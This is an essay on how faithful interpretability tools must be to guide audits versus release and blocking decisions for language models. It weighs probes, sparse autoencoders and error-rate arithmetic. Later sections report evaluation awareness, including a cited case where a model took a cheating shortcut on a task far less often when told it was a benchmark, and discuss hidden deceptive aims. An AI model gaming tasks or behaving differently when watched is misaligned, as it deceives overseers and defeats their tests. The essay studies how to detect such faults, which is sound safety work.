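# How faithful must an explanation of an AI system be? Standards for finding problems and for release and blocking decisions

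## Explanatory models of AI systems and the decisions they inform

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained system arrives at its outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and software agents. It usually produces an explanatory model, which is a simplified account of all or part of the system that a person can read or a program can act on. Developers use explanatory models to look for faults, to help decide whether a new system is fit for release, and sometimes to block a harmful request while the system is running. All explanatory models are approximate. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how closely an explanatory model matches the system it describes.

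### Activations, features and the need for a simpler model

Developers design a language model's training process, but they do not write the rules the model follows. The network learns its capabilities from data, and in almost all cases developers do not know what mechanisms it has learned, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. For a given token at a given layer, the activation is a vector h of d numbers, with d in the thousands for large models. Anyone with full access to the model can record every number, but the numbers have no labels to explain what they represent.

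Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron, a unit that contributes one number, often responds to several concepts with no evident connection. Researchers suspect this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). They therefore look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations, often a direction. The feature's strength must predict the presence of some concept, and changing the feature must change the behaviour tied to that concept.

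A large model has so many features that identifying them is not enough to make the model readable. Tracing how they affect one another during a single short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, and Ameisen and colleagues prune most of it before trying to read the rest. Any account a person can understand leaves out most of the computation, so someone has to choose what to keep.

### Surrogates, probes and descriptions in words

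A surrogate model is a simpler or more readable model that stands in for the original so that researchers can study it. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ ĥ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is a direction in the dictionary, each a is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Training reduces both the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² and a penalty on active entries. A person or another language model then labels each entry by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. A transcoder has a similar design but imitates a step of the computation, predicting a component's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, replaced one type of component throughout a model with transcoders,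 which gave them a "replacement model" whose steps they could follow. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks researchers underrated the change from describing activations to imitating computation. A transcoder can be wrong about how the computation works, whereas a dictionary for activations can be awkward without misleading anyone.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and detects one property. To build one, researchers collect activations h from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe flags any case that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, the share of real cases that the probe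 catches, but also increases the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. However, a probe covers only the property its builders chose in advance, while an SAE's dictionary may contain entries that nobody was looking for.

The newest tools describe activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) groups them as activation verbalizers. They include natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation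 where a word would normally go and writes a short description. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that it relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade a description directly. The training objective does not itself require the text to be readable, or even to relate to the activation's content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from its initial way of writing.

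### Five senses of fidelity

Calling an explanatory model faithful leaves open in what respect. At least five are in use:

- Reconstruction: the rebuilt activations lie close to the originals. An SAE takes in h and returns a ĥ that differs from it only slightly.
- Behaviour: the explanatory model gives the same outputs as the system. A surrogate picks the same next word as the original on 95 prompts out of 100.
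- Causes: the parts that the explanation names are the ones that produce the output. If a model gets from "the capital of the state containing Dallas" to "Austin" by way of a Texas feature, then swapping in a California feature should change the answer to "Sacramento".
- Truth of claims: the statements in the explanation are correct. A description may include the detail that the prompt mentions a certain king; if the prompt does not, the detail is a confabulation, a fluent but false statement.
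- Coverage: the explanation omits nothing that matters for its purpose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, one the radiologist had already found, and gives no help with risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

Reconstruction has a standard measure, the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

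Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A tool that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect tool would score 1. The measure compares vectors with vectors, so a high score is at best indirect evidence of fidelity in the other four senses.

Systems can easily behave the same way for different reasons. Olah gives the example of sorting algorithms, which put the same list in the same order by different steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls matching outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching internal steps explanatory faithfulness. When Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt, they add back to the replacement model whatever its reconstruction missed, so that all its activations and outputs on that prompt equal the original's. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. Finding out requires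 disturbing both models and comparing how they respond.

An activation can likewise be reconstructed accurately from a description that is partly false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two parts: that the activation responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second could then be deleted, or replaced with a false story about the model estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector. True wording may often score better, but the score measures whether a description picks out the right activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation does.

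A probe can extract information from a model's activations that the model never uses, so a probe's accurate predictions do not show that the information affects the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that much research implies that a model has a concept after showing only that a probe predicts a label.

Two tests of an explanation's faithfulness can disagree. Suppose a classifier rates the review "dull plot, dull acting" as negative with probability 0.95, and an explanation cites the first "dull" as the reason. The sufficiency test keeps only the cited word. If the probability is then 0.93, it has dropped by only 0.02, and the explanation looks faithful. The comprehensiveness test deletes the cited word, which should cause a large drop if the explanation is faithful. But the second "dull" keeps the probability at 0.94, so the explanation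 looks unfaithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse both measures and conclude that the general demand for faithfulness leaves such choices open. Evaluators have to decide which comparisons count and justify that decision by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

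Later writers still start from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that predates most of these tools. Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

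Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for evaluation follow from the distinction. The first is that human raters should not judge faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. The second is that better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

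Researchers at the time mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and refuted one method after another by counter-example. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. No method can therefore meet a strict standard. They asked for criteria by which researchers could call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". A method's faithfulness might vary with the model and the task, so it might be sufficient for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It might also vary across inputs, so one could rely on the explanation of a particular decision without relying on the method for every input.

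Their argument gives reason to expect errors but doesn't establish how large they are or where they fall. In practice, where errors fall can matter as much as their size. A surrogate with a small average error may have most of that error on rare inputs. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a tool and the data it receives in use, can then make those inputs common. The word "sufficiently" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the use.

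### Discovery, release and blocking

Developers put explanatory models to three uses that differ in who acts, how fast, and what happens if the output is wrong.

| | Discovery use | Release gate | Runtime blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to investigate next | Whether to deploy a model, or on what conditions | Whether to stop or alter a request or response |
| Who acts on the output | Researchers and auditors | The people responsible for the release | Software |
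| Time available | Hours to months | Typically days or weeks before launch | A moment, while the user waits |
| Check before action | A separate test of the hypothesis | Review alongside other evidence | Usually none |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted effort | A delayed or withheld model | A refusal to a legitimate user |
| Cost of a miss | A fault stays hidden unless another method finds it | A flawed model reaches every user | A harmful response gets through |

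The same tool, such as a probe for deceptive answers, can serve in every column. An auditor might use it to pick twenty transcripts out of a million to read closely, and lose an afternoon if none of them contains deception. A release committee might count its low rate of flags during testing as a reason to deploy. Engineers might build it into the running system, where it cuts off any answer that scores above the threshold and repeats its mistakes across all traffic.

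Using explanations for discovery has a long precedent outside AI safety. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point to drug discovery in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Scientists there use explanations of a model to decide which hypotheses to pursue, then verify them with physical experiments, so an explanation can be wrong without doing much harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend NLAs to auditors as a source of hypotheses, and look for confirmation by independent methods.

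A release decision often rests on not having found a problem, so it matters how completely the explanation covers the system. Barez and colleagues consider researchers who search a surrogate for "deception circuits", groups of connected components that produce deceptive behaviour, and find none. The original system may still contain one, because the surrogate can produce the same outputs through a different mechanism. The researchers have established only that they did not find a deception circuit in the surrogate. If they were using the surrogate to discover problems rather than to justify release, the same result would just lead them to look elsewhere.

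People can use an explanatory model of an AI system to choose what to investigate, or to decide whether to release the system or block a request. Mistakes have different consequences in these two uses, so the uses require different evidence. The question is how faithful the model must be, and in which respect, to guide an investigation, and what more its users need before they rely on it for a release or blocking decision.

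## How the cost of a mistake sets the fidelity required

Long before anyone tried to explain a language model, philosophers of science worked out why acting on an idea takes more evidence than investigating it. Engineers have since turned this reasoning into a procedure, and simple probability shows how far apart the standards for investigating and acting can be.

### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

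*Experience and Prediction* (Reichenbach, 1938) contrasts the way a mathematician finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public. The actual thinking is vague and skips steps, while the published argument supplies the steps that would justify the result. Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Later philosophers took the distinction to mean that a hypothesis's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, provided experiments support it. On that reading, an interpretability tool could be as unreliable as a dream and still be useful for discovery.

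The distinction alone cannot justify that much. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach used it more narrowly, to separate the psychologist's work of describing how scientists think from the philosopher's work of describing their arguments, and that he treated criticism of those arguments as a further task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, many who adopted his terms also believed that a new idea is a non-rational leap for which nobody can give rules. That view doesn't help a team decide which of 500 leads to follow up in a week.

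A more useful distinction is between accepting an idea and pursuing it. Scientists who accept a hypothesis treat it as true, but they can pursue one, by developing and testing it, without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) point out that researchers choosing what to pursue can reasonably rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for acceptance. They can also pursue rival ideas at the same time. An auditor who follows up a lead from an explanatory model is pursuing it, while a committee that releases a system because an explanation showed no fault has accepted that explanation.

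Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

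One reply is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide. An interpretability team could just tell a release committee that there is a 4% chance of a hidden fault. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. His answer describes the interpretability team's position well, whether or not it settles the philosophical question. To arrive at 4%, the team must already have judged that its test cases resemble the faults that matter, and the committee can seldom redo that judgement.

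If the evidence required depends on the use, so does the verdict on a model. Philosophers of science who hold the adequacy-for-purpose view ask whether a model is likely to achieve a particular goal for particular users, given their methods and circumstances. Accuracy matters to the extent that it serves the goal. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, gives an example from climate science. Researchers gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

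On this view, nobody can certify a sparse autoencoder as faithful enough without specifying what it will be used for. An experienced auditor may know that the labels on its dictionary entries are often too broad and discount them, but software that blocks a request whenever an entry's activation passes a threshold doesn't make that correction. A good record in audits is therefore weak evidence that the same dictionary is adequate for blocking.

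### Influence and consequence in engineering

Engineers who use computer simulations to show that medical devices are safe must also decide how good a model has to be. Their standard is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. V&V stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its predictions with reality.

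Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain the procedure. Users start with a question of interest, such as whether a redesigned implant is strong enough. They then describe the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. From this they rate two things:

- Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence.
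- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

Together, the ratings determine the model risk, and the model's credibility must be in proportion to that risk. Credibility depends partly on how closely the validation experiments resemble the intended use. Adding detail does not always increase credibility, because a more complex model usually needs more inputs, some of which may be very uncertain.

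The standard is meant to settle how much validation a use requires, since other standards already cover how to validate. *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the ASME subcommittee that drafted the standard, adds that if the validation plan is not achievable, users may have to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the requirement.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies these concepts to AI models. In one hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other example, an AI system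 inspects images of vials to check whether each contains the right volume. A wrong decision would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The FDA leaves drug discovery out of the guidance's scope, which fits the scheme, since later experiments check whatever the AI model proposes.

One set of checks can meet both a stricter and a looser requirement. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to one simulation for two uses. In the first, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate for broken ribs. In the second, it supplemented bench tests of plates with new shapes. A wrong decision would have been equally serious in both, so only the model's influence on the decision differed. Park and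 Lee carried out all the checks at the level the stand-alone use required, because checks that satisfy a higher grade also satisfy a lower one. They did vary how closely predictions had to match measurements, and allowed errors of up to 10% for the supplementary use. In the stand-alone use, the simulation predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. They did not test plates with the extra holes, and they acknowledge that doing so would provide further evidence.

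V&V 40 assumes that comparator data are available, but explanatory models of AI systems lack them. Viceconti and colleagues stress that validation requires such data, which a manufacturer can get by bending a plate. Nobody has an independent record of what a language model is computing against which to check an explanation. The nearest substitute is a model in which researchers have planted a known fault, but planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

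The two ratings can still be useful. An auditor's lead has little influence on the final decision because a separate test comes before any action, but a clean result can strongly influence a release decision, especially when the committee has little other evidence.

### When a lead is worth checking

Suppose a tool suggests a possible fault, and the suggestion has probability p of being true. Finding a real fault is worth V, and checking the lead costs c. Assume for now that the check always gives the right answer. The expected gain from checking is

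pV − c

so the lead is worth checking when pV > c, or equivalently when p > c/V. Let c be one day of an auditor's time, and suppose that finding a real fault is worth 50 such days. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. A tool whose leads are right only 3% of the time still pays, because checking 100 leads takes 100 days and turns up three faults worth 150.

The rule depends only on how often the leads are right, so an explanation could be wrong about most of the model's computation and still be worth having if it points to a real fault more than once in 50 attempts.

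The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made a similar argument in his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). He advised scientists to try a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely. This follows from the discovery rule, by which the lead with more probability per day of checking should go first if two leads would be equally valuable. A 5% lead that takes three days to check gives about 1.7 percentage points a day, while a 30% lead that takes thirty days gives one.

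Peirce also distrusted advance estimates of likelihood, which he considered mostly subjective. An audit team can avoid some of this guesswork by recording how many of a tool's past leads turned out to be true. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup develops Peirce's ideas and argues that people should judge the generation of hypotheses by whether the results are worth pursuing. The team can use its record to apply that test to the tool.

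### What a clean result is worth

A release committee often has to decide what to make of a tool that found nothing. Let s be the tool's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, with each model counting as one case. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a fault after a clean result = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f)

The top of the fraction is the probability of a clean result if the fault is present, and the bottom is the probability if the fault is absent. When s equals f, the fraction is 1 and the clean result carries no information about the fault.

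Suppose that 10% of models like this one have the fault, and that the tool detects it in 60% of faulty models (s = 0.6) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault, and the tool misses 40 of them. It passes 810 of the 900 sound models. So 40 of the 850 models with a clean result are faulty, or about 4.7%, roughly half the original 10%.

If the committee wants the risk down to 0.1%, the odds must fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111. With f still at 0.1, the miss rate 1 − s can be no higher than 0.9/111, or 0.8%, so the tool would need a sensitivity of about 99.2%. Fewer false alarms would hardly help, because the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on sensitivity. Even with f = 0, the original tool would leave a risk of 4.3%.

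A target like 0.1% could come from weighing the two possible mistakes, as in Rudner's argument. Let L be the loss from releasing a faulty model and G the loss from withholding a sound one. Releasing has the lower expected loss when the odds of a fault are below G/L. A committee that considers a faulty release 999 times as bad as a needless delay should therefore require the probability of a fault to be below 0.1%. A committee that considers it only 15 times as bad needs odds below 1 to 15. The prior odds of 1 to 9 are too high for either committee. A clean result from the 60% tool lowers them to about 1 to 20, which is low enough for the second committee but not for the first.

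Showing that a tool has a sensitivity of 99.2% is also difficult. A team would have to test it on about 370 known faults without a miss to rule out a lower figure at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect record on a dozen faults is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 78%. Even the larger test would show how well the tool finds unknown faults only if the known faults were representative of them.

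Using several tools can make up for the weakness of each only if they miss different faults. Six tools like the one in the example would bring the risk below 0.1% if their errors were independent. But tools that read the same activations, or search the same surrogate, probably miss some of the same faults. If one fault in five leaves no trace that any of the tools can detect, the risk stays above 2% no matter how many of them find nothing.

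### Why a finding needs less of the tool

An alarm, by contrast, multiplies the odds of a fault by s/f, which is 6, raising them from 1:9 to 2:3. Out of the 1,000 models, the tool flags 60 faulty ones and 90 sound ones, so a committee that treated every alarm as proof of a fault would be wrong 60% of the time.

However, an alarm gives investigators something to examine. They can read the flagged transcripts, try to provoke the behaviour, or change the relevant activations and see what happens. Suppose their follow-up test confirms 90% of real faults and 1% of false alarms. A confirmation multiplies the odds of a real fault by 90, raising the probability from 40% to over 98%.

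Investigators need only one example to show that a fault exists. If they get a model to reveal a password it should have kept secret, they have established the fault, whether or not the explanation that led them to it was faithful.

When auditors use an explanation tool to find faults, enough of its claims must be true to make checking them worthwhile, since a false claim wastes a day of an auditor's time. When they use it to show that a model has no faults, its coverage must be nearly complete, because they have to rule out faults on every input the model might receive. A clean result doesn't indicate where a missed fault would be, so auditors can check it only by repeating the whole search by other means. Without that second search, the release committee has only the tool's sensitivity to rely on.

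The asymmetry depends on being able to confirm the finding, and sometimes that is impossible. If a tool indicates that a model has a hidden aim it has not yet acted on, there may be no behaviour to test, and the probability that the aim is real may stay near 40%. Runtime blocking leaves no time to confirm an alarm, and when harmful requests are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good probe.

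A clean result can be reported as a broad claim or a narrow one. No current test can show that a model has no dangerous faults, but a team can build test cases and measure sensitivity for the claim that the model does not insert a particular security flaw into a particular kind of code. The V&V 40 subcommittee recommended narrowing the claim in this way when a validation plan proves unachievable.

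### Standards for discovery

Even under the discovery rule, the choice of tool matters because leads take time to test. In a 1901 text, republished as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), Peirce warned that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. Auditors have days or weeks, so a tool that can produce a thousand plausible leads overnight may leave them worse off.

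The rule can account for this if c includes the value of whatever else the auditor could have done with the time. Suppose a second source gives leads that are right 10% of the time. With V = 50 and c = 1, checking one of those leads has an expected gain of 4, compared with 0.5 for a 3% lead. The auditor should therefore check all the 10% leads before any of the 3% leads. Duerr and Fischer similarly distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing before the alternatives. Comparing alternatives can also justify using a weak tool. If one transcript in a thousand contains the fault, leads that are right 3% of the time are 30 times better than choosing transcripts at random.

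A vivid explanation can also bias the check. An auditor who has just read that a model "is planning to deceive the user" may see deception in an ambiguous transcript. The check is then no longer independent of the lead and may confirm a false one, whereas the rule assumed that the check never errs. Suppose it wrongly confirms 5% of false leads. Out of 100 leads, the auditor will confirm three real faults and about five imaginary ones. If each imaginary fault wastes another 20 days, perhaps on needless retraining, the expected gain per lead falls from 0.5 days to about −0.5, and the leads are no longer worth checking.

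Auditors can address this by improving the check, which is usually easier than making the tool more faithful. Peirce wanted every hypothesis tested by its predictions, and auditors can write those predictions down before they look at the evidence. They can also ask a colleague who has not read the explanation to judge the transcripts. Investigating several explanations at once may help too, since an auditor with three candidates has less reason to defend any one of them.

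Blind spots are harder to deal with, because the discovery rule applies only to leads that the tool produces. If a tool cannot represent faults that appear only in very long conversations, it will never produce a lead about one. A team could follow the rule perfectly, pursue only leads worth checking, and still never look for those faults.

Discovery therefore requires coverage, but the investigation as a whole can provide it. A team can spend some of its time on methods with different weaknesses, such as reading random transcripts or testing long conversations directly. An incomplete tool does little damage when the investigation has other sources of leads. But if the team reports that it found nothing, anyone who cites that report in favour of release needs to know how likely the whole investigation was to detect a problem if there was one.

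These objections show that discovery has its own standards, which concern how a tool's leads compare with other leads, how independent the checks are, and how varied the team's methods are. None of these standards requires every explanation to be accurate, so explanations used for discovery can still be less faithful than those used for release decisions.

### Comparing a tool with the alternatives

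The opposite objection is that requiring a sensitivity of 99.2% is unreasonable. Committees have to decide with whatever evidence is available, and in the worked example the tool reduces the risk from 10% to 4.7%. Rejecting it for failing to reach 0.1% would leave the risk at 10%.

This is a good argument for adding the tool to the existing evidence, but a much weaker one for replacing any of that evidence. Suppose the prior risk is still 10%, and the laboratory already has a behavioural test, which examines only the model's outputs, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate.

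| Evidence, with every result clean | Risk that the model is faulty |
|---|---|
| Interpretability tool alone | 4.7% |
| Behavioural test alone | 2.4% |
| Both, with independent errors | 1.1% |
| Both, if the tool catches only faults that the behavioural test also catches | No lower than 2.4% |

Adding the tool can more than halve the risk that remains after the behavioural test, while replacing the test with the tool nearly doubles that risk. V&V 40 accounts for this difference through model influence. In the FDA's vial example, the AI system likewise needs less credibility because the manufacturer keeps measuring samples.

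A committee can also replace evidence without meaning to. It might shorten the behavioural testing because a clean result from the interpretability tool reassured it. If that reduced the behavioural test's sensitivity from 80% to 55%, it would cancel the benefit of the extra tool. With any further reduction, the risk after two clean results would be higher than after a clean result from the original behavioural test alone.

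The objection also overlooks that a committee can postpone the release, limit it to a small group of users, or add safeguards. The best evidence available may still be too weak for an unrestricted release, and on Rudner's argument the threshold does not fall just because better evidence is hard to get. Waiting also has drawbacks, which belong in the calculation as part of G. If withholding a sound model would do serious harm, the committee can reasonably accept a higher risk of releasing a faulty one.

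The usefulness of an imperfect tool in a release decision therefore depends on the ratio of L to G. At a ratio of 5, the committee would release the model on the prior odds alone. A clean result from the 60% tool would not change that decision, but an alarm would be reason to hold the model back while investigators look into the alarm. At a ratio of 15, the committee would withhold the model by default, but a clean result would be enough to release it. At a ratio of 100, the committee would withhold the model whatever the tool found, and only stronger evidence from elsewhere could justify a release.

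## Whether a gate needs a faithful explanation or only a reliable test

The odds formula for a clean result uses only a tool's sensitivity and false positive rate. It doesn't require an account of why the tool works or how the model under test arrives at its answers, so a release committee might conclude that a gate needs known error rates and no explanation. Others reply that error rates hold only under conditions like those in which they were measured, and that any claim about other conditions requires a correct account of what causes the model's behaviour.

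### Licensing a system without explaining it

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, take the first side for AI in fields such as health care, credit and criminal justice. They agree that looking inside a model can expose faults that behavioural tests miss. The fallacy, in their view, is to make such evidence the decisive condition for deployment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

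1. Ability on one task is a poor guide to ability on a similar one, so a gate should authorise a particular use rather than a model in general.
2. For a particular use, institutions can check outputs, watch for failures and withdraw permission without knowing how the system works.
3. Institutions already govern human experts in this way.
4. Therefore authorisation need not wait until someone has explained the system's internals.

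The evidence offered for the first premise is a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. The example given for the third premise is surgeons. A licensing board has no theory of how a surgeon thinks, and relies on examinations, supervised practice, outcome records, malpractice liability and a procedure for withdrawing the licence.

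In place of an explanation, Konrad and colleagues set six requirements. Authorisation should cover only a stated domain, and outsiders should be able to check the system independently. Someone must monitor it after release, and a named party must answer for it. The people it affects need a way to challenge its decisions, and there must be triggers, set in advance, for revoking permission. Each requirement scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score decides the outcome:

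VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Strong evidence on five requirements therefore cannot make up for the absence of the sixth. This is a strict rule. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices that found a prospective study of post-release performance for only 62.

A score of 1 means that a safeguard is present and well documented. But the rule sets no minimum sensitivity, so a committee that follows it still has to work out how much evidence a pass provides.

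Konrad and colleagues also rely on a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found that hazard detection was 53 percentage points better from a model's internal representations than from its own output. They take this to show that understanding a model does not bring control over it. The result counts against using interpretability to repair a model, but a gate only has to detect problems, and the internal representations were better for that. A committee could reasonably hold back a medical assistant whose activations contain information about a hazard that its answers leave out.

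### When measured error rates stop applying

The second premise is the weakest. An error rate is an average over a set of test cases, and it carries over to deployment only if the cases there are similar. A regulator can arrange that similarity for a device that reads one kind of scan. Arranging it is much harder for a software agent that works for hours on varied tasks and meets situations nobody listed beforehand.

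Testing can also change the behaviour under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. In this case the tests understated how well the models behaved in real use, but the committee could not have learned that from the test results alone.

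A test that is reliable for one model version may not be reliable for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These numbers are tentative, because the experiment took a couple of days and covered a single environment. Still, a laboratory that had found its test insensitive to such cues on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

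Monitoring and revocation deal with surprises like these after the first failure. That may be good enough for a lender, who can reverse a bad decision, but not where the first failure could be a catastrophe. The comparison with surgeons also leaves out that examiners have generations of surgeons to learn from, and can assume that a new one resembles the others in most respects. A new model has no such record, and its copies can make the same mistake in many places at once.

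Konrad and colleagues answer that a use with no adequate check should not be authorised, except as decision support under a named, accountable person. They also concede that evidence about a model's internals is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal, and that it is plausibly the most direct signal of a hidden deceptive aim. These concessions make their position more defensible, but they mean that some gates need evidence from inside the model.

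### The argument from untested conditions

The case for requiring an explanation can be put like this:

1. Tests show how a model behaves in conditions like those of the tests.
2. After release the model will meet other conditions, and its behaviour in some of them may matter a great deal.
3. Predicting behaviour in new conditions requires knowing what causes it.
4. Therefore a gate meant to cover untested conditions needs a faithful account of those causes.

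Fidelity here means fidelity to the causes of a model's behavior, because a model that relies on a brittle shortcut can behave exactly like one that relies on sound computation (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to deception in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it tends to deceive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, and thought such scans would likely become a key part of how laboratories test and deploy their most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether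 they lose control of it.

The third premise is too strong. A committee can sometimes do without knowledge of causes by keeping deployment close to the tested conditions, for instance by releasing the model for one task or giving it few permissions. If a committee wants to extrapolate beyond those conditions, an explanation helps less than the argument assumes, because researchers establish explanations by experiments on particular inputs, and the explanations may not hold for new ones. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from a model's activations on chat conversations but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

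Another difficulty is knowing whether an explanation is complete. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted the argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks its supporters see the deep flaws in behavioural testing but overlook equally deep ones in interpretability. To rule out deception, researchers would have to know that they had missed nothing, and he doubts that anyone can say whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Barring a breakthrough, he expects neither approach to provide roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than people. He would still use both because they can make different mistakes.

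Even a correct explanation has to persuade people who did not produce it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that other kinds of evidence probably won't be legible. This is a problem for any gate that relies on such evidence and that outsiders must be able to check.

### Three conditions for treating an explanation as evaluation

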